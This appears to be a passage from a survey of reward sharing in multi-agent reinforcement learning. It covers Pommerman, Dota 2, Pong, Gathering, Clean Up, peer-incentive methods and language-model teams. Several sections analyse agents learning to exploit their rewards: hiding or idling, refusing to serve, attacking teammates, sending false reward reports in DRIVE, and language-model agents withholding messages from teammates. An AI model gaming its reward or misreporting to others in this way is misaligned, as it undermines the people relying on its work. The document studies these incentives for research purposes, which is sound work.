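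To keep the agent from learning to stop using bombs, the researchers also changed its actions. The agent now chooses one of the board's 121 cells as a destination instead of choosing a direction, and a standard route-finding program works out the next step. Placing a bomb is the 122nd option. An untrained agent that chooses at random therefore places a bomb in about one in 122 steps, compared with one in six under the original rules. That may help, because the agent has more time to learn to move before its own bombs kill it, but the paper doesn't test the change separately.

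The discount factor started at 0.5 and rose during training. At 0.5, a death ten steps away has a weight of 0.001, so it barely discourages the agent from placing a bomb. A death two steps away has a weight of 0.25, which gives the agent a clear reason to move away from the bomb. Peng and colleagues observed that agents with small discount factors tended to learn to escape explosions, while larger ones led them to plan routes to distant items.

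The order of training also mattered. Agents that hadn't learned early on to place bombs beside wooden walls could still learn advanced skills later, such as kicking bombs. But they never learned that basic skill, even when the researchers reset the discount factor to its starting value.

The stages differed in teammates, rewards, permitted actions and discount factors, so Navocado's success doesn't show which change made the agents less passive. The paper gives learning curves and the competition result but no table of matches against other teams. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their agent struggles to learn to collaborate with a teammate it can't see.

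### Training without the teammate

In *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019) dealt with the credit assignment problem by removing the teammate. They first trained a network to copy SimpleAgent's moves from 50,000 games, then improved it with PPO over another 100,000. During PPO training, the teammate blew itself up at the start of every match, so the learner played alone against two opponents. It received a reward of −1 if both opponents were alive at the end, 0.5 if one was and 1 if neither was.

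An idle agent can no longer earn reward from its teammate's work. But the learner also has no teammate to hit, so this phase doesn't teach it to avoid hitting one when it later plays in a team. The reward still counts enemies that kill themselves, so an agent can earn reward by waiting. An agent that kills one enemy also gets 0.5 whether or not it survives.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second agent with plain PPO and a live SimpleAgent as its teammate. The trained agent stopped placing bombs, even to break walls, and stayed in its own quarter of the board. It won few matches, and most of those wins came when an opponent killed itself or the agent's teammate killed the opponents.

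This comparison doesn't show that the live teammate caused the passivity, because the second agent also trained without the modified reward, the gradually harder opponents and two corrections to its moves. Another agent trained with neither a teammate nor the gradually harder opponents and learned slowly, so removing the teammate was not enough. A further agent faced the harder opponents but kept the original reward of −1 for both ties and losses, and it got worse against a SimpleAgent that placed no bombs. Making a tie as bad as a loss removes a reason to hide, but an agent that rarely wins then gets −1 in almost every game and can't learn which actions were better.

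The first correction detects when an agent is stuck or moving back and forth and makes it follow SimpleAgent for two or three steps. The second blocks moves that would kill the agent. The table shows the PPO team's results with each correction over 1,000 games per pairing, against SimpleAgent and against the passive agent that places no bombs.

| Corrections | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
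| None | SimpleAgent | 34.7% | 37.9% | 27.3% |
| Breaking loops | SimpleAgent | 42.6% | 45.0% | 12.3% |
| Blocking deadly moves | SimpleAgent | 62.2% | 7.9% | 29.8% |
| Both | SimpleAgent | 77.8% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| None | Passive agent | 0.7% | 13.8% | 85.5% |
| Breaking loops | Passive agent | 6.7% | 69.0% | 23.9% |
| Blocking deadly moves | Passive agent | 2.6% | 1.1% | 96.3% |

The first correction made the PPO team more active, but the team then lost 69% of its matches against passive opponents, which didn't attack. If those opponents really placed no bombs, every PPO agent that died was killed by its own bomb or a teammate's. The paper doesn't separate the two cases. With both corrections, the team won 31.3% of its matches against the passive opponents, though the paper's figures for losses and ties in this pairing don't add up.

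The corrections also explain most of the team's success against SimpleAgent. With both corrections, a network that had only copied SimpleAgent won 75.6% of matches, compared with 77.8% after PPO. Against Skynet, the full version won 45.1% of matches, lost 12.6% and tied 42.3%. It was clearly the stronger team, but this doesn't show that removing the teammate made it stronger.

### A curriculum followed by self-play

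A later system, from Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, begins with three scripted opponents. The first stands still, the second moves and dodges, and the third also places bombs at random. The learner moves on when it wins 55% of its matches. Its reward combines small payments for exploring with a reward for the match:

reward = α × exploration reward + (1 − α) × match reward

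| Event | Type | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up an item | Exploration | 0.1 |
| Placing a bomb | Exploration | 0.005 |
| Each enemy dead at the end | Match | 1 |
| The agent's own death | Match | −1 |
| Tie | Match | −1 |

The weight α depends on x, the average number of enemies that die per match:

α = 1 − tanh(1.2x)

At x = 0, α is 1, so the agent earns a small reward for each bomb and loses nothing when a bomb kills it, except the exploration rewards it could still have earned. (The paper also gives a starting value of 0 for α, but this contradicts its formula and the behavior it describes.) At an average of 0.5 enemy deaths per match, α falls to 0.46 and dying lowers the agent's reward by 0.54. At an average of one, the penalty is 0.83. The agent therefore learns to use bombs before it faces the full penalty for dying.

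If the agent does worse against a new opponent, α rises again and the agent goes back to exploring. Huynh and colleagues compared this with a weight that falls at a steady rate regardless of performance. The agent trained that way got past the first opponent but not the second. They note that a better steady schedule might have worked, but someone would have to find it by hand.

Under the match reward, a surviving agent whose team ties without killing anyone gets −1, the same as an agent that dies in a loss without any enemy deaths, so hiding until time runs out is no better than losing. But the reward has no term for a teammate's death. An agent whose bomb kills both an enemy and its teammate still earns the full 1 for the enemy, and it loses reward only if the teammate's absence makes a win less likely.

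After the curriculum, five copies of the agent trained against each other and the three scripted opponents, using only the match reward. The researchers kept the scripted opponents so that agents wouldn't forget earlier skills. If an agent won less than 45% of its matches, they could replace it with a copy of a stronger one.

| Opponent | Type | Wins for Huynh and colleagues' agent |
|---|---|---|
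| SimpleAgent | Scripted | 98.9% |
| Skynet | Learning | 96.2% |
| Navocado | Learning | 88.3% |
| Neoteric | Scripted | 87.7% |
| dypm | Tree search | 30.0% |
| Five others | Tree search or communication between teammates | 1.8% to 8.9% |

Tree search simulates possible future moves before each choice, which helps an agent see whether a bomb will trap it. The results show that learning agents had improved a great deal since 2018. The results don't show how much the penalty for ties, the changing weight or the self-play contributed, because the researchers varied only the weight's schedule. The researchers also reported only win rates, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining matches were ties.

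Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TLeague*, had already trained a Pommerman team from scratch by self-play. The team played 35% of its matches against its current self and the rest against earlier versions. A critic that received information from both teammates estimated the team's return. The team won more often than it lost against both SimpleAgent and Navocado. Each point on the published curves is based on 100 games. The paper doesn't compare this critic with separate ones, so the team's success may have come mainly from the variety of opponents.

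### OpenAI Five's team spirit

OpenAI Five, which shared rewards in the mean form, learned Dota 2 by self-play. OpenAI raised the sharing weight τ, or "team spirit", during training. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI explained that the final goal was for the team to win, but that less sharing early on gave agents clearer rewards for learning to fight individually.

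In the mean form with five agents and τ = 0.3, a teammate's reward counts 8% as much as the agent's own. If all five rewards vary independently by the same amount, the four teammates together add noise 0.16 times as large as the variation from the agent's own reward. At τ = 1, the noise is twice as large as that variation.

However, low sharing can also reward agents for harming teammates. In the running example, where an attack earns the attacker 1 and its teammate −2, attacking increases the attacker's shared reward until τ exceeds 5/6. If τ rises gradually, it passes that threshold only late in training, so agents may first have to unlearn habits that hurt their teammates. Dota 2 players can rarely attack their own side, so such habits would mostly involve leaving a teammate to die or taking resources it needs.

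The published evidence for raising τ is a comparison of early training at several fixed values. At first τ = 0 did best, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. OpenAI expected full sharing to be best later, but the comparison didn't run long enough to test this. The complete system beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, so the training worked as a whole, but the win doesn't show that the schedule for τ was necessary.

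OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each agent's reward. Without this, two teams could both earn high rewards by collecting gold and avoiding each other. If each agent on both teams earns a reward of 10, the subtraction leaves everyone with 0. A team then benefits only by doing better than its opponents, regardless of how its members share rewards.

### Teams that hide at home

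Passivity is still a problem. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a game in which two teams of five fight until one reaches 20 points. A kill is worth one point, or two if the victim dies in the strip around its own starting area. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the match is a draw if neither team wins within 300 steps. Agents can't aim attacks at teammates, but they can undo a teammate's work. For example, one type of agent can trap an enemy, but any later damage frees the enemy.

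During training, agents also earned small rewards for kills, damage and useful healing, and lost reward for dying. Hawili and colleagues found that teams learned to hide in their own starting area and mostly healed teammates who were already at full health. The researchers therefore penalized agents for standing in that area and rewarded healing only when it restored lost health.

The double points already given for kills at home discourage hiding only if opponents attack. In the final training setup, a team played 60% of its games against its current self and another 20% against recent copies of itself. If all of these teams hide, nobody dies at home and the rule has no effect. A penalty for standing at home, by contrast, applies whatever the opponents do.

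Teams trained with the penalty learned to fight. After 40 million game steps, all six learning methods still lost to the scripted opponents. By about 250 million steps, kills per game had risen from 6–13 to 16–19, deaths had fallen or stayed level, and all six methods ranked above the scripted opponents. The main paper doesn't report win rates for teams trained without the penalty, so the size of its effect is unclear.

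Hawili and colleagues also found that stronger teams died less often but did not kill faster. This pattern comes from only nine teams and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the many measures they tested. Still, it suggests that agents can play well while avoiding death, as long as they don't avoid it by hiding.

### Paying only for the final blow

Agents can also hesitate to attack when the reward for a kill goes to the agent that lands the final blow. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two armies of 64 agents by self-play. An agent earned 5 for killing an enemy and lost 0.1 for each attack, 0.1 for dying and 0.005 for each move. The researchers observed that agents hesitated to attack first, and attributed this to the reward for the final blow.

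Suppose an enemy dies after six hits, and one agent lands the first five while its teammate lands the last. The first agent gets −0.5 and the teammate gets 4.9. Each would rather arrive late, even though the team loses time if both wait. With additive sharing at ρ = 1/2, the first agent would get −0.5 + 2.45 = 1.95, so it would benefit from starting the attack. Dividing the 5 in proportion to damage would give it 4.17 − 0.5 = 3.67 without any sharing. *MARL-BattleGrounds* rewards damage in a similar way.

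Ma and colleagues based their explanation on watching games, and didn't train agents with a different reward for kills. The learning method also affected agents' behavior. With the paper's method, which gives more weight to the most influential neighbors, nearby teammates came to help when one agent attacked. An older method, which averages over all neighbors, led to more frontal attacks. Both armies became cautious when few agents were left, which could also reflect the danger of attacking without support.

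### Separating the effects of sharing and opponents

To find out whether a behavior comes from shared rewards or from the opponents, researchers need to change one and keep the other fixed. Gao and colleagues came close to this when they tested Skynet against two versions of SimpleAgent, a scripted player. Skynet won about 70% of matches against the original version, but about 10% against a version that places a bomb only when it is certain to kill. Skynet's agents and their training were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the opponents. Much of a team's success against SimpleAgent may therefore depend on SimpleAgent's mistakes.

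Shared rewards can't be the main reason agents stop placing bombs. Resnick and colleagues describe the problem as a general difficulty of Pommerman, which also has a version without teams. But a shared reward can make the problem worse, because an agent that does nothing sometimes wins through its teammate's kills. Stronger opponents wouldn't remove this error in credit, although an idle agent would hurt the team more against them.

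Agents' reluctance to strike first is instead a reason to share rewards more, since it arises when they share too little. Opponents also affect this reluctance, because an enemy that attacks immediately leaves agents less time to wait for a chance to land the final blow.

It is harder to tell whether shared rewards led teams to hide at home. Three of the six learning methods in *MARL-BattleGrounds* gave each agent the total of its team's small rewards, while the other three rewarded agents individually. Hawili and colleagues don't report whether teams hid more with shared or individual rewards. Recurrent IPPO, which uses individual rewards, produced the strongest team, but the methods also differ in how they learn.

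None of the Pommerman studies described here reports how many agents died from a teammate's bomb, so we can't tell from their win rates whether agents learned to spare their teammates. To test whether shared rewards teach agents to do this, researchers could train teams with and without a penalty for killing a teammate, against the same opponents, and record whose bomb caused each death.

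## Individual, team and fully shared rewards where agents may attack one another

In matches between fixed teams, the rules determine who is a teammate and who is an opponent. In other environments any agent can attack any other, and whether two agents act as partners or rivals depends on their rewards. Researchers can study this effect by changing only the rewards.

### One number in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles to hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two independent learners on this game. A player always received −1 for missing the ball. They varied the reward for scoring from 1, as in the ordinary competitive game, to −1, so that both players lost 1 whenever either missed.

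| Reward for scoring | Average hits per rally | Average frames before a serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 393 |

The players became cooperative abruptly. Rallies got shorter as the reward for scoring fell to 0, and at −0.5 they were still shorter than in the competitive game. At −0.75 they were about 66 times as long as at −0.5. The players now hit the ball straight across instead of bouncing it off the walls, and sometimes kept it in play indefinitely. Other rallies ended much sooner, so the last two averages have standard deviations of more than 530 hits. All the figures come from ten test games per trained pair, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers trained the players again.

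A moderate penalty for scoring may have had so little effect because scoring immediately can still lose less than continuing the rally. As a rough calculation, suppose the players are equally good and the reward for scoring is −0.5. A player that continues the rally will eventually lose either 1 by conceding or 0.5 by scoring, which is 0.75 on average. Scoring now loses only 0.5, so it is better unless the player expects the rally to last long enough for discounting to shrink the future loss by more than a third. If the reward for scoring is −0.75, discounting only has to shrink the loss by more than a seventh. Players therefore have a reason to continue a rally if they can already sustain one, and otherwise have a reason to end it.

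Cooperative Pong lowers the reward for scoring instead of sharing rewards between players. This works like a harm penalty on the scorer that rises from 0 to 2. The ordinary rewards for a point are 1 and −1, so full sharing would give both players 0 whatever happened, leaving them nothing to learn from.

The penalty also made players avoid starting the game. The player that has just scored must serve, and when scoring earned zero or negative reward, players learned not to serve. During the tests, 1% of actions were random, and serving is one of four actions, so a player that never chooses to serve still serves by chance about once in 400 frames. Most of the lower rows of the table are close to that number. These players could only lose reward by playing, so refusing to serve was their best policy. A designer who wanted long rallies would also have to reward hitting the ball.

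### Scarcity and the beam in Gathering

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied attacks that don't directly change the reward of either the attacker or the target. In their game Gathering, two independent learners earn 1 for each apple they pick, and a picked apple grows back after a fixed time. Each agent can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set number of steps. Firing can therefore benefit an agent only by helping it get more apples.

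The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps with different regrowth and removal times. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when hit agents stayed away for longer. These differences appeared early and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, it nearly always made them fire more.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose one apple appears every ten steps and two agents each get half of them. Removing the rival for 25 steps brings the attacker 1.25 more apples. If aiming takes four steps, in which the attacker would have picked 0.2 apples, its net gain is 1.05. With a removal of only five steps, the gain drops to 0.05. And if apples appear faster than two agents can pick them, the attacker gains nothing from the rival's absence and wastes the time it spends aiming. (In the first case the rival loses 1.25 apples, so the attack would stop paying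 at an additive sharing weight of 1.05/1.25 = 0.84.)

Leibo and colleagues introduced the term sequential social dilemma for games like this, in which cooperation is a way of acting over many steps rather than a single choice. An agent's return is R when both agents cooperate and P when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, if 2R exceeds T + S, and if either T exceeds R (greed) or P exceeds S (fear). To check this for Gathering, Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful agents, trained with plentiful apples and short removals, against aggressive ones, trained with scarce apples and long removals. The returns formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both greed and fear favor aggression.

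In their second game, Wolfpack, when one of two wolves catches the prey, the other also receives a reward if it is close enough. The wolves hunted together more often when the researchers raised the reward for a joint capture or widened the area in which it applied.

### Theft, defense and punishment

In Gathering, agents use the beam to take apples a rival would have picked, but in other games the same act can protect a resource. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine environments in which researchers can compare individual rewards, a common reward and several degrees of sharing. In one version of Commons Harvest, apples grow in two rooms with one entrance each, and an agent can guard a room by zapping intruders, which sends them back to a starting point. In another version, each room has two entrances, so two agents have to guard it together. In Clean Up, agents can also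 use a beam to punish others for picking apples without cleaning the river.

A program that counts hits records the same event in each case, even though the cases differ in what the target would have done if it had not been hit. Suppose an intruder is about to take the last apple in a patch that would otherwise produce ten more. If a guard zaps the intruder, the intruder loses that apple and a few others, but the group keeps the patch. A penalty for every hit discourages the guard as much as the thief. Under a shared reward, guarding raises the guard's reward, while the theft in the Gathering example lowers the thief's, provided that agents learn the long-term effects.

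A shared reward can also favor attacks. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) estimated the returns in a two-agent version of Harvest where agents can stun each other. Two peaceful agents that waited for apples to regrow earned about 0.3 each per step, and two aggressive ones earned 0.06 each. When only one was aggressive, it earned 0.9 and its victim earned −0.01. The paper describes this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the four returns are in the right order for one. But an aggressive and a peaceful agent earn 0.89 together, compared with about 0.6 for two peaceful ones, so the game fails the condition that two cooperators must earn more in total than a defector and a cooperator (2R > T + S). If the two agents fully shared these rewards, they would do best by having one keep the other stunned. A designer who wanted to prevent this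 would need a separate penalty for harm.

### Teams inside a larger group

A designer can also choose a middle ground between individual rewards and full sharing by dividing the agents into teams that share rewards only among themselves. In Radke and colleagues' version of Clean Up, six agents earned more in two or three teams than in one, and how they divided the work helps explain why. In one team of six, usually four agents cleaned the river and two picked apples. In two teams of three or three teams of two, usually two cleaned and four picked, which produced more apples. Without any sharing, in the training run that the paper shows in detail, five agents relied on a single cleaner and few apples grew.

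Every member of the single team would have gained from the better division, so the agents had an incentive to adopt it but failed to learn it. With three teams of two, one team picked apples while the other two cleaned, so rewards were less equal than with two teams of three. All agents could also punish others with a beam but rarely did, so these results concern free-riding more than attacks.

Radke, Larson and Brecht later gave each agent a "credo", a set of weights on its own reward, its team's and the whole group's. They found that complete common interest was again not always best. A version of the formula with averages is

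r′ᵢ = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × group average,

where ψ, φ and ω add up to 1. These weights determine whom an agent has a reason to attack. Take three teams of two, with ψ = 0.2, φ = 0.5 and ω = 0.3. An agent's own reward then has a total weight of 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.5, its teammate's has 0.3 and an outsider's has 0.05. In the running example, where an attack earns the attacker 1 and costs the victim 2, attacking a teammate changes the attacker's reward by 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Attacking an outsider changes it by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

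Agents with these weights would learn to spare teammates and attack everyone else. Even with no weight on an agent's own reward (ψ = 0), attacking an outsider increases the attacker's weighted reward unless ω exceeds 3/4, because the team's average includes the attacker's gain but not the outsider's loss.

### Attacks and sharing in an open world

*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) compares individual rewards, attacks and full sharing in a game modeled on Minecraft. Four agents gather materials, make tools and try to survive. An agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as placing a crafting table or making a pickaxe. It also gains or loses 0.1 for every point of health it gains or loses.

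In the baseline, agents had individual rewards and could not attack each other. One variant enabled attacks, and another trained all agents on a collective reward. The paper shows the results only as plots.

| Condition | Achievements | How often agents were within view of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards, no attacks | Most | In between |
| Attacks enabled | Fewer than baseline | Least |
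| Collective reward | Fewer than baseline | Most |

For scale, agents with individual rewards in another of the paper's experiments reached about 15 of the 22 achievements.

Ye and colleagues conclude that competition lowered performance, but they also rewarded agents directly for attacking. An attack takes one point of health from the victim and gives the attacker half a point. The researchers added a reward of 1 for the attacker and a penalty of 0.5 for the victim. Including the rewards for health, an attack changes the attacker's reward by up to 1.05 and the victim's by −0.6, so it raises their combined reward by up to 0.45. Even agents that fully shared these rewards would learn to attack, unless the damage prevented the victim from reaching enough later achievements to outweigh this gain.

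Agents are also rewarded only once for each achievement, but for every attack. They can earn as much from 22 attacks as from all 22 achievements, so they may have reached fewer achievements because they were earning their reward from attacks instead. The episodes in this comparison had no fixed length, and an agent that died early had less time to achieve anything. Enabling attacks without rewarding them would show whether the danger alone lowers performance.

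Ye and colleagues suggest that agents given the collective reward probably received a noisier signal about which of their actions had helped. If the four agents' rewards vary independently by the same amount, each agent needs about four times as much experience to measure the effect of its own actions as accurately as it would with an individual reward.

The researchers didn't test this explanation, and another of their experiments suggests a different one. When they rewarded agents for staying within view of each other, the agents stayed closer together but reached fewer achievements. The researchers think that staying together leaves less time for exploring and collecting resources. Agents with the collective reward also stayed closer together, so they may have done worse for the same reason. Distance can't be the whole explanation, since agents in the attack condition kept apart and also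 did worse. Training with the collective reward for four times as long would help distinguish the two explanations, because more experience reduces the effect of noise but not the time lost to crowding.

The baseline agents helped each other without sharing any reward. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had placed it more than 90% of the time. If agents picked tables at random, the figure would be about 75%. An agent that builds a table for itself leaves it behind for others to use, even though its reward gives it no reason to help them.

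### Who pays for a punishment

A designer may prefer to let the agents themselves discourage harm. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version of Clean Up in which an agent can fire a penalty beam at any other agent. Firing reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and removes the target from the game for 25 steps.

Only the punisher loses reward for punishing, but everyone benefits if the target starts cleaning the river. Suppose six agents share the orchard, and a punished agent then cleans enough to grow three more apples, half an apple for each agent. The punisher loses 1 and gains 0.5, so it does better if another agent does the punishing. Agents can therefore free-ride on punishment just as they do on cleaning.

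Sharing rewards doesn't solve this problem when the punishment is so severe. Under full sharing, each use of the beam lowers the group's total reward by at least 51, far more than three apples are worth. Even slight sharing makes agents stop firing. If removing a rival brings the attacker two more apples, the attacker's net gain is 1 and the target loses at least 50, so an additive sharing weight above 1/50 removes the incentive to attack. The same weight also removes the incentive to punish when the punisher would gain 1, because the formula is the same for both.

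Punishment can still be worthwhile if it permanently changes the target's behavior, because the group loses reward once and benefits for a long time. For this to happen, the target must connect its loss with its failure to clean. If it instead learns that the loss follows from standing near a certain agent, it will avoid that agent and go on picking apples.

### Paying the victim

In peer incentivization methods, agents reward or penalize each other by directly changing the rewards they learn from, so they don't need a beam. Altmann and colleagues describe several of these methods. In gifting, an agent can take an extra action that gives another agent reward. In LIO, short for Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents, each agent learns how much reward to give the others for their actions. In MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. Two cooperating agents each gain 2x, while a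 defector in effect gives x to the agent it exploits.

Inequity aversion lowers an agent's own reward when it earns less than others and, usually by a smaller amount, when it earns more. It transfers no reward between agents. The table applies several rules to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each agent −1 and mutual defection −2, with x = 1 and the inequity-aversion settings from the paper's experiments (5 for earning less, 0.05 for earning more).

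| Rule | Defector | Agent it exploits | Each agent if both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Inequity aversion | −0.15 | −18 | −1 |
| MATE | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| DRIVE | −3 | 0 | −1 |

With these settings, inequity aversion penalizes the victim by 15 and the defector by only 0.15, so an agent still gets more reward by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating. The weight on earning more than the other agent would have to exceed 1/3 to remove that advantage.

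In DRIVE, the paper's own method, an agent whose last step went at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbors. Each neighbor subtracts the reported reward from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbor subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own reward. In the table, the defector reports 0 and the victim's average is −3, so the difference is −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the victim with 0, exactly swapping their rewards.

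In a two-agent exchange, where only the attacker sends a report, the attacker's reward after the exchange always equals the victim's average. The strength of the sanction therefore depends on how often attacks occur. In the running example, an attacker that constantly exploits the same victim gets −2 per attack. But if the two agents usually earn 0 and the attack is rare, the victim's average is still close to 0, so the attacker receives about what it would have received for leaving the victim alone.

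### Incentives when rewards change

A fixed payment can stop working when the scale of the game's rewards changes, for example because a sensor wears out or demand for a product rises. MATE makes cooperation the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if its token is worth at least the larger of P − S and (T − R)/3, which is 1 in the table's game. If all rewards grow fivefold, the token has to be worth 5, and agents that still exchange tokens of 1 have a reason to defect. The same happens to a fixed harm penalty when the gains from harm grow. DRIVE avoids this because its payments grow with the rewards.

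Altmann and colleagues tested the methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Harvest with twelve agents, and in a coin game with two or four agents. In the coin game, an agent earns 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin has another agent's color, the other agent loses 2, the same amounts as in the running example. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in the coin games and in Harvest.

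The researchers changed the scale of the rewards over 4,000 rounds of training. In one test the rewards grew fivefold, and in others they shrank to about 2% of their original size, grew in steps or fluctuated. DRIVE stayed cooperative except for brief dips when the fluctuating rewards came close to zero. MATE got worse in every case except Harvest with steadily growing rewards. MATE's threshold explains why it failed when rewards grew, but not why it failed when they shrank, since a token of 1 is then more than large enough. Perhaps the tokens outweighed the game's own shrunken rewards, and the agents learned mainly to collect tokens.

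The cooperation scores don't show whether agents attacked each other less. The main score for Harvest is the average time at which agents pick apples. A later time can mean that agents let apples regrow, but it can also mean that they stunned each other, because stunned agents can't pick apples. The paper also reports the number of agents free to act at each step. On that measure, MATE did better than DRIVE under three of the four reward changes, even though most of MATE's other results had worsened.

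### When a sanction becomes an attack

Incentive payments can lower another agent's reward, so agents can misuse them. DRIVE relies on truthful reports. Suppose an agent picks an apple and reports a reward of 1, and a neighbor whose average reward is 0 replies with −10 instead of the truthful −1. If both apply the rule, the first agent loses 10 and the neighbor gains 10. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could penalize cooperating agents and that this makes the method fragile.

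An offender can also avoid the sanction by not reporting its reward, and in the two-agent case it then keeps its full gain. The paper argues that such an agent gives up the benefits of later exchanges. But no method that relies on agents reporting on themselves can penalize an agent that always attacks and never reports. In the experiments, the training program made every agent follow the rule. DRIVE is therefore better suited to a designer who trains all the agents than to independent owners whose agents could learn to lie.

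Even when agents report honestly, DRIVE compares their rewards without accounting for how they earned them. An agent that earns 1 through its own work, beside a neighbor that averages 0, has to give up the 1 just as it would if it had stolen it. The paper claims that its method doesn't confuse legitimate differences with exploitation, but nothing in the formula could distinguish them. In larger groups, DRIVE also compensates bystanders. Suppose an attacker earns 1, its victim averages −2 and two uninvolved neighbors average 0. The victim replies with −3 and the bystanders with −1 each. The attacker then loses 3, the victim gains 3, and each bystander gains 1 although nobody harmed it.

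Compensating agents for being harmed can give them a reason to seek harm. When DRIVE exchanges the two rewards completely, the exploited agent in the table gets 0, more than the −1 it gets when both cooperate. This incentive does no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agent can't make its partner defect. In a game where agents can attack with a beam, an agent could walk into the line of fire to get the compensation.

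*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can also put pressure on each other through their ordinary actions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds, each learning agent had an individual reward and received no payments. It played half of its episodes against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate, but they ended up defecting if they trained only against each other or if the researchers told them what kind of partner they had.

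Weis and colleagues explain the result in terms of extortion. An agent that meets many unfamiliar partners learns to adapt to each one during the episode. A partner can exploit this by cooperating just often enough to keep the agent cooperating, while taking the larger share of the reward. When the researchers froze such an adaptable agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to do this. But when they trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating. This requires each agent to be able to respond in the next round. An agent that a beam has removed from the game can't respond, so the result may not carry over to games like Gathering.

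## Language-model teams trained on one reward

Language models can also work in teams, for example by dividing up a programming project. They mostly harm teammates by withholding information, making false reports or leaving work undone. Researchers have begun to train such teams on a single reward for the team's result.

### One advantage for every member

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In training, each token counts as an action, and the reward often arrives only when the team has finished. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, have eight separate teams attempt each problem and compare the results. Every token that any member of team g writes gets the same advantage:

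A_g = (R_g − average reward of the eight teams) / standard deviation of their rewards

As in other policy-gradient methods, training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Each agent is trained only on the tokens it writes, not on the messages it receives.

Suppose four teams attempt a problem. Two succeed and earn 1, and two fail and earn 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token gets an advantage of +1 in the successful teams and −1 in the failed ones. If one member of a successful team did an irrelevant calculation, the update makes that calculation more likely. The update also makes the output of every member of a failed team less likely, even if that member did everything right.

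Such errors average out if the unhelpful behavior makes teams fail more often. Suppose half of all teams have an idle member and succeed 40% of the time, while the others succeed 60% of the time. The average advantage is −0.2 in teams with an idle member and +0.2 in the others. This difference reaches three times its standard error after about 110 teams of each kind. Jha and colleagues use 128 or 256 teams per update, depending on the task, so large batches can partly replace a method that divides credit. But if the idle member makes no difference to the result, its tokens have an average advantage of 0, and training does not discourage idleness.

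Their full reward also includes a small cost for writing:

R = S(1 − 0.25u)

S is 1 if at least one member gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the fraction of its token allowance that the team used. Suppose all four teams succeed, two using 20% of their allowance and two using 60%. Their rewards are 0.95 and 0.85, but dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. The longer successful attempts therefore get the same advantage as the failed attempts in the first example. Once most teams succeed, training mainly teaches agents to write less, which saves tokens but could discourage messages that are only occasionally useful.

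### Four agents with private numbers

The s³ teams consist of four copies of the same small Qwen3 model. They have no leader, roles or fixed speaking order, and each agent decides when to send and read messages.

In the first task, each of four agents receives a number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if at least one agent lists all four numbers in order. In the second, the agents search separate copies of the same maze, and the team succeeds when one agent reaches the exit. The researchers trained teams for 200 updates with either the shared reward or individual rewards, which an agent earned only for its own correct list or for reaching the exit itself. They then tested each team six times on 32 new problems.

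| Training | Success with numbers | Success in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 93% | 90% |
| Individual rewards | 13% | 91% |
| Imitating successful teams | 35% | Not tested |
| Shared reward without messages | Not tested | 70% |
| Agents trained alone, best of four attempts | Not tested | 80% |

In the number task, sending a number helps only the other agents, so an agent with individual rewards gains nothing directly by sending and uses up some of its tokens. Over training, more of these agents read their messages before sending anything, and many never sent their number. In 74% of the failed teams late in training, at least one agent had sent no messages.

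Late in training, agents that stayed silent gave a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages. But teams with a silent agent succeeded 6.1 percentage points less often than other teams on the same problem. These are correlations, so silence may not have caused all of either difference, but they fit the earlier calculation of when harming teammates benefits an agent under individual rewards.

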